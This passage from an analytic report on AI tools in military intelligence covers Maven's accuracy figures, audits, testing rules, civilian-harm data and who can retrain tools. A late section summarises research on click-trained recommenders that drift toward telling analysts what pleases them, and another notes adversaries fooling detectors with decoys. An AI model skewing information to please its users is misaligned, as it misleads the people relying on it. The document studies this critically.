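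But the interviews and the experiments also cover different things. An explanation may lead a person to trust a tool more without making better decisions, as in the tests of Facewise and the Scorecard. And analysts often use "explanation" to mean a setting, a source or a known limit, whereas several experiments supplied general facts about the model. In the terms of CREST's framework, the participants wanted the reasons as well as the features.

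The tools differed too. Dorton and Stanley count rule-based systems as AI and admit that they often could not tell what kind of software a participant had used. One network-management system dated from the 1980s. A programmer can state exactly why a fixed rule labelled a contact as hostile, whereas explanations of a neural network's outputs are usually estimates. People who learned to value explanations while using older software could easily trust explanations of neural networks more than they should.

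Dorton and Harper published their first findings before language models came into wide use, and some of what their participants relied on will not carry over. One participant had come to trust an algorithm because it was consistently imperfect. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so its user can't learn its faults in the same way. SCSP (2024), an American policy research group, covered language models in workshops with technologists and with intelligence and defence staff in Washington and Canberra. In the resulting report, SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argue that these models could revolutionise analysis that draws on all kinds of sources. Their claim is about the models' potential and is much less specific than an account of what went wrong on a particular watch.

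The experiments may also miss real benefits. The signals team may have improved its work by using the tool for a different task, but participants in a one-hour test usually have to use the tool as the researcher set it up. They also don't typically have to defend their answers afterwards, whereas the sailor at sea had to report to an officer who could ask how he or she knew, and who remembered the answer for months.

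## Tests, audits and operational records of military tools

Interviews show how a tool failed on a particular watch. Governments have better evidence of how often tools fail across a whole force, from tests before fielding, audits of the programmes that buy the tools, and records of operations. Most of this evidence is secret, and the public part often measures something other than accuracy.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

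The best-known figures come from a February 2024 report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson. In tests, she wrote, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed Maven's use for targeting, managed 84%. The software did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data.

The figures don't show whether 60% is precision or recall. Suppose that 100 tanks stand in a test area. One detector flags 65 objects, of which 60 are tanks. Another flags 158, of which 95 are tanks. The first has a recall of 60% and the second a precision of 60%, so a reporter could describe either as right about 60% of the time. An analyst could accept most of the first detector's boxes but would have to search for the 40 tanks it missed. If she used the second, she would have only 5 tanks left to find but 63 boxes to reject. The figures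 also don't show which sensor and threshold were used, how many objects there were, or whether the soldiers had the same images and as much time as they wanted.

Even if both numbers are recall, the software can still be useful despite its lower score. If the soldiers only have time to search a tenth of the images, they will find about 8 tanks in 100, while software that searches every image will find 60. If both search the same images and their misses are independent, together they will find about 94 in 100 of the tanks in them. They will find fewer if the same camouflage hides tanks from both.

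*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), describes Maven's first deployment, in Somalia in 2017. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Its detections were still wrong more than half the time. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of an investigation that cites the book, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, gives a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan that fell to 30% in the Philippines.

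The fall is consistent with distribution shift, but a simpler explanation could be that the objects the detector sought were rarer in the Philippines, which retraining would not change. If "success" means precision, the odds that an alarm is correct fell from 70:30 to 30:70, a factor of about 5.4. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would show this drop if the odds of an object being present were 5.4 times lower.

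These figures also aren't independent, because they all come from one reporter and her sources. And they describe old models. Under the contracts of 2018 to 2020, developers delivered an improved algorithm every six months, and at that pace about five versions would have followed the one in the 2024 report. The newest result in Manson's account dates from 2025 and concerns software carried on drones. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that developers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, and that these sometimes recognised a destroyer, but that automatic target recognition on the drones has not been successful. That description doesn't include an error rate, and the software ran on a drone's small onboard computer rather than on the system an analyst uses at her desk.

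### Inspectors, auditors and accreditation

The Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement, held by ECS Federal, MORSE Corporation and Carnegie Mellon University, and found that officials had monitored all five properly. The project team met the contractors every week and inspected the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding. But it had never formally written down its metrics and procedures, so the knowledge could be lost when staff left. The team supplied the missing documents by the end of the evaluation, and the inspectors closed their recommendation to produce them.

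The inspectors did not test Maven's software, so an analyst can't learn from their account how often it was wrong. They compared contract files with procurement rules and held interviews, by teleconference because of the pandemic. Their account is more informative about who saw the test results. On all five agreements, the chief of the Maven team was the technical monitor. He reviewed the testing reports and sent his inspection reports to the contracting officer's representative, who kept them in a quality-assurance file. He probably understood the software better than anyone else available, but he also had the most to gain from good results.

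The same office's earlier evaluation of the Maven team, from November 2019, is classified. Kraus notes that Maven has also been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret results are better or worse than the published ones. Officials like to publicise successes, and disappointed insiders like to tell reporters about failures, so the public figures could be too favourable or too unfavourable.

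Other audits have looked at management more broadly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in June 2023 that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024) reported that the Inspector General was evaluating procurement, strategy, policy and AI adoption at the Chief Digital and AI Office, which now oversees Maven. Auditors can establish whether anyone was supposed to measure errors, but they rarely measure the errors themselves.

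In August 2024 the director of NGA, the US imagery agency, announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models used for national security (DefenseScoop, 2024). The scheme, called AGAIM, evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of a programme's model development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). Under a later campaign, companies can submit their models to a 90-day process, and accreditation could help them win contracts, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

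Accreditation of this kind could have caught some of the problems in earlier sections, such as labellers who had no way to answer "I don't know", or radar images in which the type of vehicle can be identified from the ground around it. But it assesses how a company built and tested a model, so a properly accredited model may still miss launchers in snow because nobody expected to use it there. Before relying on the accreditation, an analyst should ask which version the agency accredited, on what imagery, and what has changed since.

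### What the testing rules require, and who sees the results

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in weapons, was revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing of weapon systems with autonomous functions, so that they work as intended against an adversary who adapts. Whether it covers Maven depends on whether Maven is a weapon system or software that supplies information to one. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, agreed with Manson that it was a weapon system. His opinion doesn't settle the matter, but if Maven is a weapon system, the directive's testing rules would apply to much of what appears on an analyst's screen.

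A Pentagon manual of December 2024 calls for AI to be tested under realistic conditions in programmes that the department's operational test office oversees. It requires the tests to cover how well people and the software work together, and calls for further tests as the system changes. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that something close to this is needed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 46 posts, about half its former strength, which left fewer people to enforce the manual. His AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding, and set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by law.

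Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Project teams have to define the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work, test it in those conditions and keep checking it throughout its life. Each part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI, and the riskiest projects need approval at a higher level. The directive applies to AI in general, so it covers analytic tools as well as weapons.

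Under both countries' rules, test results go mostly to programme managers and the officials who accept the risk and, in the American case, partly to Congress. An analyst gets them only if somebody passes them down at a classification level she can read. A single page giving recall by terrain, season and vehicle type would let her judge most of what she sees.

### The Army memo about a "black box"

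A customer may know little about a system it has paid for. In a leaked memo from September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, called an early version of Next Generation Command and Control a "black box" and rated it a very high risk. The system links soldiers, sensors and commanders, and the defence company Anduril was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The Army couldn't control who saw what, couldn't see what users were doing and couldn't verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their clearance. One outside application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three more had over 200 each that still needed assessment.

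Anduril replied that press reports about the memo reflected an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army said that it had mitigated the deficiencies, and its chief information officer presented the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing them. Outsiders cannot independently verify these claims.

The memo concerned security and did not address analytic accuracy. A network with perfect access controls can still label a fuel lorry as a launcher. But one of the faults matters for accuracy too, because without a record of what users see, accept and dismiss, a unit can't measure whether its analysts rely on the tool when they should.

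### Raven Sentry's attack warnings

The record of Raven Sentry, a model that American intelligence staff in Afghanistan used to predict insurgent attacks, includes a usable error rate. The staff began work on it in 2019 and used unclassified data such as weather, past attacks, news reports and commercial satellite images. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who served there as an intelligence officer, wrote in the Army War College's journal *Parameters* in 2024 that by October 2020 the model was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts but much faster. According to *The Economist*, this meant that when the model gave an attack its highest probability, 80 to 90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time. The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021.

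Whether the model was overconfident depends on how many warnings there were. A warning that read as "very likely" in the terms of Directive 203 described events that were only "likely". But if 14 out of 20 warnings came true, the 95% interval would run from about 46 to 88%, which includes a true rate of 85%.

Warnings can also prevent the attacks they predict. Suppose that 85 of 100 warnings were correct, but in 15 of those cases the insurgents stayed away because the defenders sent reinforcements. The log would show 70 attacks and 30 false alarms, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. A unit that acts on its warnings can't always tell a wrong forecast from a successful defence. It could estimate how many apparent false alarms were prevented attacks by checking how often attacks followed warnings that arrived too late for anyone to act on, if there were enough of these warnings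 and only chance had delayed them.

The 70% figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many attacks came without a warning. The staff could easily have counted those from a list of all attacks, because an attack on a government building is noticed even if the software didn't predict it, whereas a hidden launcher that the software misses stays hidden. Without that number and the base rate, even a good precision figure is hard to judge. If insurgents attacked a certain town in 65% of all two-week periods, a model whose warnings about that town were right 70% of the time would have been only slightly more precise than warning of an attack in every period.

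### Scarlet Dragon

The claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 comes from a series of Army exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers and developers practise finding targets, getting permission to strike and, in the later stages, firing live rounds at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test in 2020, in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was an old tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

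Probasco (2024) studied the exercises in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did so with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Her team drew on interviews, press reports and contract data, and attended an exercise in June 2023. The study covers how the Army built the system. She deliberately left out details of its use because the military still depends on it.

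The comparison measures only labour, so the ratio would be the same if the smaller cell picked more wrong targets than the larger one had. The 2003 cell worked in a war, against people who hid and shot back, while the corps worked in exercises. Satellites, networks and digital maps also improved over the twenty years between the two, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference. The count of 20 leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies that contributed software. The saving is still real, because a gap of a hundred to one is too large for such adjustments to remove, and soldiers without the software had to move data between systems by hand.

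Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. In a cell of 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it is not enough to search for a second source of information about a lorry beside a wood.

In an early account, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the October 2021 exercise cut part of the process from up to five hours to one, "while also improving accuracy". Accuracy could mean identifying the right object, giving the right coordinates or hitting the right place, and a system may improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

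The exercises could produce better evidence than a war, because the organisers know where the practice targets are and can count the ones the software missed. Probasco reports that soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers were able to improve it. The corps could give its analysts recall figures for each kind of weather.

### Maven in Ukraine and Iran

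Military staff have used Maven on a much larger scale in real wars. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models performed poorly at first. They had not been adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, according to Manson in Bateman and Manson. The Americans collected more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight and began passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. Kraus reports that they passed on 70 on some days and 267 on one day. A reader can't tell whether the 267 reflected better software, more Russian vehicles in the open or a lower threshold without knowing how many of the points were real.

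The numbers were larger still in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 7,800 by 27 March, according to figures Manson quotes in the same interview, whose transcript is machine-made. She says that Maven and the language model Claude both supported the operations. Claude sped up the steps that lead to a decision but didn't find targets in imagery. In GZERO Media (2026) she says that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Hvylya reports that a targeting cell can now go from detection to strike in minutes rather than hours. Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command calls shorter kill chains (the steps from finding a target to striking it) "universally good".

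Speed helps against a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but approving more targets can also mean more errors, even when the error rate falls. Suppose a cell approves 1,000 targets a day, of which 95% are valid, and a new tool raises this to 5,000 a day, of which 98% are valid. The error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the number of wrongly approved targets doubles from 50 to 100 a day. A spokesman could accurately cite the lower error rate, and a critic could accurately cite the higher number of errors.

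A count of targets struck doesn't even give the first of these rates. A missile may hit exactly the point it was sent to, but the building there may no longer be what the database says it is. To find out, somebody has to assess each strike afterwards, ideally with information that wasn't used to choose the target. In a fast war, the analysts who could do this are also needed for the next day's targets. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

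### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The military responds to such worries by saying that a commander always makes the final decision. According to GZERO Media, Manson's book describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them.

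It sounds like automation bias, the excessive reliance that the experiments with cadets measured, but the account alone can't show that. How damning it is depends on how accurate the detections were. Suppose each detection was independent of the others. If 99% were correct, ten in a row would all be correct about 90% of the time. If 60% were correct, that would happen about 0.6% of the time, so a targeter who accepted ten in a row would almost certainly have accepted some errors. The targeter may have been looking at tanks on an open road, where a glance is enough, or at rooftops in a town, where it may not be.

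The log of his clicks wouldn't resolve this either, because a log of nothing but acceptances looks the same whether he examined every image and agreed or had stopped looking. His commander would need to know how long he kept each image open and how many of the errors deliberately planted in the queue he caught. The second figure would also make the phrase "human in the loop" somewhat more specific, because the unit could state what share of errors its human catches.

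People in the military assured Manson that they can limit such errors rather well. She told NPR (2026) that this claim "needs to be continually tested".

### AI's part in reported targeting errors

One case connects a Maven detection to specific deaths. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim, opened a second review after NPR investigated,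 and never released the results.

The software correctly reported a vehicle that people had missed, so an accuracy test would count this as a success. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake came when people judged the vehicle to be a threat in the middle of a raid. A better detector wouldn't have prevented that. More time might have, or a rule requiring a second source for any new detection before anyone fires, although such a rule could also have exposed the soldiers on the ground to a real attack.

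Less is known about the strike that killed more than 175 pupils and staff at a girls' school in Minab during the war with Iran. In March 2026 it was still unknown whether AI had helped choose the target, according to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. Hehir (2026), who argues for tighter limits in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, notes that the blame has fallen mainly on human error. Software could still have contributed. If a person fails to update a record and a program then ranks targets from it, the deaths have both a human and a technical cause, and improving either the record-keeping or the program might have prevented them.

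Hehir writes that when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the department replied that it could not determine whether AI had been involved. If so, even someone with full access to classified files could not calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong, because the files don't distinguish them from other strikes. Recording the source of each target would take a few seconds per strike.

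### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The largest attempt at a comparison uses data from Somalia. The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, published it on 18 November 2026. Manson reports that Maven's software reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny gives the figures needed to calculate the deaths per strike.

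| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. Chance could have produced the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the later 153, which fits the published fractions, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

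American policy changed in the same period. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. An analyst who worked in a strike cell there in 2018 said in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, while in Africa the requirements were lower and there was almost no quality control on vetting. Each of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software. The new rules also took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes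 some of their effects.

Record-keeping may have changed too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. If monitoring became more thorough later, better counting would explain part of the rise. *US Forces in Somalia* also gives an estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, but the two minimums in the table add up to 104 in four years alone. The new comparison presumably includes alleged strikes that Airwars doesn't classify as likely American ones.

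The military's own count is far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command maintained that its air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven allegations from the first half of 2019 alone, with at least 18 civilians killed or wounded, but the command accepted none of them. DoD OIG's *Re-Announcement of Evaluation of Kinetic Targeting Processes* (2021) announced that the Inspector General would resume a suspended evaluation of whether the command followed its procedures for reducing civilian casualties. The 2026 investigation contains no reply from the Pentagon, but it includes Palantir's statement that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

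Shabibi claims that there is no evidence for the view of Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim to have shown that it caused the deaths. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version on Airwars' site, points out that the military keeps secret which strikes the software aided, so he considers firm conclusions about AI's role almost impossible. The Somali data supports his claim, but it can't show that Maven increased harm. If the looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, Maven would have saved 21 lives, and the table would look the same.

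Advocates have the same difficulty with their own examples. Kraus reports that after an American drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would be alive if the military had deployed AI on its drone cameras sooner. The software might have spotted the children, or it might only have correctly labelled the car as a car, which would not have shown whether it was a threat.

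The Pentagon could narrow the dispute without revealing how Maven works. For each theatre and year, it could publish how many strikes began with a Maven detection and how many of those it found had caused civilian casualties, along with the same two numbers for all other strikes. The comparison should separate planned targets from fleeting ones, because commanders may turn to Maven for fleeting targets, which are already riskier. People outside the command would also need to be able to check the casualty investigations, since the command and Airwars disagreed about how many civilians had died in Somalia.

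## Who can change the tool, and how

When Maven's vision models did badly in snow in Ukraine, companies retrained them overnight. Few units get such fast support. An analyst who finds that her detector misses launchers in snow can usually change very little herself, and has to persuade a contractor or a programme office to do the rest.

### The argument for letting analysts retrain their tools

Iain Cruickshank, then an Army captain working on a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2020 that intelligence units could not keep pace with a changing battlefield if only contractors could adjust the units' software. In his example, a unit has a program that finds military vehicles in satellite images, but the unit's mission changes to counter-insurgency and it now needs to find people on foot carrying weapons. If the program is closed, the unit has to pay for a new one, but if it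 is open, analysts can change the algorithm or retrain it on new data. Cruickshank also claimed that analysts who configure an algorithm have to understand how well it performs on their data, which makes it easier to judge how much to trust its outputs.

He is right that conditions can change faster than contracts allow for. Under the early Maven agreements, an improved algorithm arrived every six months, so an update for snow could arrive after the snow had melted. But the overnight work for Ukraine shows that contractors can be fast when a customer matters enough, and developers at the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises also improved an algorithm that had got worse with the weather. Retraining alone would not solve the problem in his example, however. The unit would first need better images, because in an image with half-metre pixels, a person covers one or two pixels and a rifle less than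 one.

Cruickshank adds that no algorithm or set of data will always produce the best battlefield intelligence, and calls this a direct result of the No Free Lunch theorem. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible relation between images and labels. For example, if three tiles remain unseen and each either holds a launcher or doesn't, there are eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally likely, every prediction method gets 1.5 of the three tiles right on average, whatever it learned from earlier tiles.

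That average includes worlds in which launchers look like ponds. Real launchers are long, wheeled vehicles in every climate, so much of what a model learned in the desert can still apply in snow. The theorem also applies to the retrained model, so if it proved that the old model was useless in snow, it would prove that retraining was useless too. A test on local images can show whether a particular detector needs retraining, and a single model trained on both deserts and snow might pass in both places.

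The claim about confidence is more useful, although Cruickshank cites no test of it. An analyst learns how often the tool is wrong if she tries several settings on cases with known answers, but not if she just lowers the threshold until the map looks the way she expected. A colleague who never changes the settings but keeps a log of checked detections may know the tool's errors just as well. Configuring the tool therefore helps mainly by giving people a reason to measure its errors.

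### How closed the products still are

In 2020 Cruickshank described nearly all analysis software in use, including Palantir's, as closed. Analysts could not add their own algorithms or even give feedback to the existing ones. They had to search half a dozen databases through menus, download the results as spreadsheet files and correct the date formats by hand.

Gathering data is the problem that has eased most. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. CSIS says the Maven Smart System now brings the sources together on one map. Users can also confirm or correct the labels that vision models attach to objects and, without writing code, can build, test and release functions that run on a language model. In a Palantir example from March 2026, the platform took in detections from another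 company's AI system.

However, access varies between systems. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official complains about being unable to connect other software to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose language models, or to build agents, assistants that carry out several steps on their own. The official also says that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home. Yet a photograph in the same article shows sailors in Hawaii learning to build agents in July, so what users can do may depend on where they work.

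Cruickshank's description is therefore out of date for the software around the models, but it still seems largely true of the models themselves. CSIS describes the validation of labels but no way for an analyst to retrain a vision model with them. NGA, the imagery agency, was responsible for producing those models.

### What each change requires

| Change | Who can usually make it | What needs testing afterwards |
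|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The analyst, if her display has the setting, or an administrator | Recall and false alarms at the new setting |
| Score correction | Anyone with a log of scores and outcomes | Calibration on cases not used for the correction |
| Prompt or list of sources | The analyst, or whoever built a shared assistant | A fixed set of past questions, including those the tool used to get right |
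| Fine-tuning on local labels | An engineer with the weights, labelled examples and computing power | Everything, in the old conditions as well as the new |
| Different model | The platform contractor, with government approval | Everything, including prompts and corrections made for the old model |
| New code | Analysts who can program, where the platform allows it | The code and every output that depends on it |

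Suppose a unit moves the launcher detector from the desert to a snow-covered country. The detector again searches 10,000 tiles, 50 of which hold a launcher. It learned to rely on tracks in sand, but here the launchers stand on ploughed roads. All the figures are invented.

| Detector | Launchers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As delivered, in the desert | 45 | 199 |
| As delivered, in snow | 20 | 100 |
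| Lower threshold, in snow | 30 | 796 |
| Fine-tuned, in snow | 36 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned, back in the desert | 35 | 199 |

The analyst can lower the threshold within minutes. A launcher without visible tracks scored 0.25 in the earlier masking test, so a threshold of 0.2 recovers some of the launchers she was missing. The tool then finds ten more launchers but raises 696 more false alarms, or about 70 for each extra launcher. At two minutes per check, she spends about two hours and twenty minutes to find each one. That may be worth the time for a week while somebody prepares a better remedy.

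Correcting the scores can show the analyst that a tile scoring 0.7 now has a 20% chance of containing a launcher, for instance, so that she stops writing "likely". But it doesn't help her find more launchers, because the usual corrections leave the tiles in the same order. If a snow-covered lorry scores higher than a launcher before the correction, it still will afterwards.

Fine-tuning starts with the trained model. An engineer runs it on labelled snow images and adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The model keeps most of what it learned about wheels and outlines but comes to rely less on tracks. It may also become less accurate in the desert, as in the last row of the table, because the adjustments target only errors on snow images. Engineers can limit this loss by mixing desert images into the new training data, if the contractor provides them.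 Otherwise, the unit can keep both the original and fine-tuned versions and choose between them by terrain.

The unit might also find another detector already trained on northern winters. It could from the first day work better than a fine-tuned one, but its errors would be unfamiliar, and the log from the desert would not help the analyst anticipate them.

Code is most useful for the steps around the model. A programmer in the section could stop the software from linking detections to radio intercepts with imprecise positions, the mistake it made with the fuel lorry, or write a script that lists the tiles on which two detectors disagree. Cruickshank accepts that local programming brings bugs and corrupted data, and proposes to contain them by supervising the code and running it in isolated environments. Someone also has to maintain the script after its author moves to another post.

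With a language model, analysts can change more themselves. If a search for the 4th Missile Battalion misses reports that mention only its commander, the analyst can add the commander's name to the question, or have the builder of a shared assistant add a list of names to its instructions. She can also remove a collection that repeats a discredited informant's claims. These changes to the model's input don't remove what it learned in training, such as an old news story about where the battalion is based. A new instruction can also make answers to other questions worse. For example, an assistant told to report only confirmed movements may leave out the one unconfirmed report that matters. The unit should therefore rerun questions that used to work after adding an instruction.

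### Why a unit might leave retraining to others

A unit seldom has many labelled examples. Suppose it has photographed 60 launchers in snow, all at two depots. A model fine-tuned on those photographs can find all 60 by learning to recognise the depots' fences, then miss launchers at the edge of a wood. Engineers call this *overfitting*. If the unit holds back ten of the 60 for a test and the model finds seven, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 40% to 89%. Even that range is too optimistic if the model has learned the fences, because the test photographs come from the same two depots.

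A low rate of labelling errors does more damage when targets are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tiles contain a launcher, and that a tired analyst finds them all but also marks 2% of the empty tiles as launchers. That adds 19 false examples, so more than a quarter of the tiles labelled as launchers in the training data are empty.

There are also security reasons. Copies of a model on many local computers are easier to steal than one in a guarded data centre, and an adversary with a copy can test camouflage against it until the detector no longer responds. The adversary might also place decoys where he expects a unit to photograph and label them. Cruickshank himself urged military intelligence to study these ways of fooling algorithms.

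If 12 brigades each retrain their detector every three months, they produce 48 versions a year, but a central team that needs two weeks to test each one properly can check only 26. Two neighbouring brigades may also report different numbers of launchers because their software differs, and a headquarters that compares the reports could mistake the difference for an enemy movement.

Supporters of local tuning have reasonable answers to much of this. Before any retraining begins, a unit can set aside test images from depots that won't appear in the training images. With 50 launchers in the test collection, the unit could compare the detectors in the table fairly well. The interval for recall in snow would run from about 28 to 54% for the delivered model and from 58 to 83% for the fine-tuned one. But the scores become less reliable as engineers reuse the collection to choose between versions.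 If they try 20 versions that all have a true recall of 70% and make independent errors, the best will score about 82% by luck, so they need fresh cases to measure the version they choose.

Version records let the unit see which model produced a detection, and keeping the previous version lets it go back within minutes if the new one fails, which is called a *rollback*. A rollback doesn't correct the reports analysts wrote while the new version was in use, so somebody has to find and recheck them. It is safer to first run the new version alongside the old one for a week or two without displaying its results, and to examine the cases where the two differ.

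Engineers placed with units reduce the delay that Cruickshank complained about, and they can ask an analyst why a label looks wrong while she still remembers the image. But they are scarce, so a small unit will rarely have one.

For most units, the best arrangement is probably for analysts to control the threshold, the labels and the local test collection, and for an engineer, at the unit or in a central team, to retrain the tool. No new version goes onto analysts' screens until it has passed the local test and a common test on other terrain. In an emergency, a commander could still accept an untested version, but she should know it is untested and have it labelled that way on the display.

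### When a tool learns from clicks

Some software changes without anyone deciding to retrain it. A *recommender* selects items for a user who hasn't asked a question, as a news feed does. It usually learns what to select from clicks and reading time. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Jonathan Stray, 2023) examines what could happen if such a system chose reports for intelligence analysts. The paper is a review that draws on other researchers' simulations and contains no new simulations or experiments.

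In an invented example of the simplest kind of feedback loop, a tool ranks reports on two regions, north and south, that are equally useful to the analyst. By chance, it puts the northern reports first. The analyst runs out of time, so she opens 30% of the reports near the top and 20% of those further down. Every night the software sets the next day's mix in proportion to her clicks, so the ratio of northern to southern reports grows by half each day (30 ÷ 20 = 1.5). If the mix starts even, northern reports make up 88% of the list after five days and 98% after ten, although nothing has happened in the north to explain the increase.

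Developers can correct for this by estimating how often she would have opened a report regardless of its position. For example, if the software had put each region first on half of the days, she would have opened 25% of the reports on each. Stray expects the methods developed for shops and social media to handle this problem adequately, along with the related problem of analysts reading a report because their colleagues did.

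A loop that runs through the analyst's beliefs is harder to correct. After reading about the north for a month, she may come to think it more important, and her clicks will then reflect what she sincerely believes. Several simulations show users narrowing what they read in this way. They typically assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen, so they show the consequences of that assumption more than its truth. Stray considers it significant that many differently built simulations produce this narrowing. The evidence from real platforms is weaker. A review of hundreds of studies found that digital media use correlates with political polarisation, but when researchers paid people to stay off social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some places and rose in others.

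In intelligence, the loop can also extend to collection. An analyst who thinks the north is more important may request more satellite passes over it, which give the tool more reports from the north to rank. Even a fair ranking would then favour the north. Stray compares this to former intelligence officer Paul Pillar's account of the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When policymakers keep asking about certain topics, the amount of reporting on those topics makes them look like a bigger part of the problem than they are.

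Settings that let users adjust the selection are of limited help, because few people use them and an analyst has to notice a bias before she can correct it. Stray's main proposal is to have people rate a sample of the tool's selections against an existing scale based on Directive 203. Developers could use the ratings to monitor the tool and to train a second model that predicts how a rater would judge each new report. This would be expensive, it isn't clear who would do the rating, and the result could at best be as unbiased as a careful human analyst. A cheaper addition is to reserve, say, one place in ten for randomly chosen reports, which would give the analyst some evidence about what the ranking leaves out.

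The same thing can happen to the launcher detector. If engineers retrain it on the boxes that analysts accepted and treat every unflagged tile as empty, the half-hidden launcher that scored 0.46 is labeled as empty forest. Each round of retraining then makes the detector slightly more likely to miss launchers like it. Engineers can correct this by also training on tiles that analysts searched without the tool's help.

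### What the contract settles

Whether a unit can do any of this depends heavily on terms agreed before the analyst saw the tool. In US defence procurement, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it normally gets broad rights to use, alter and share the code. For a commercial product, it normally gets the same licence as the company's other customers, unless it negotiates broader rights.

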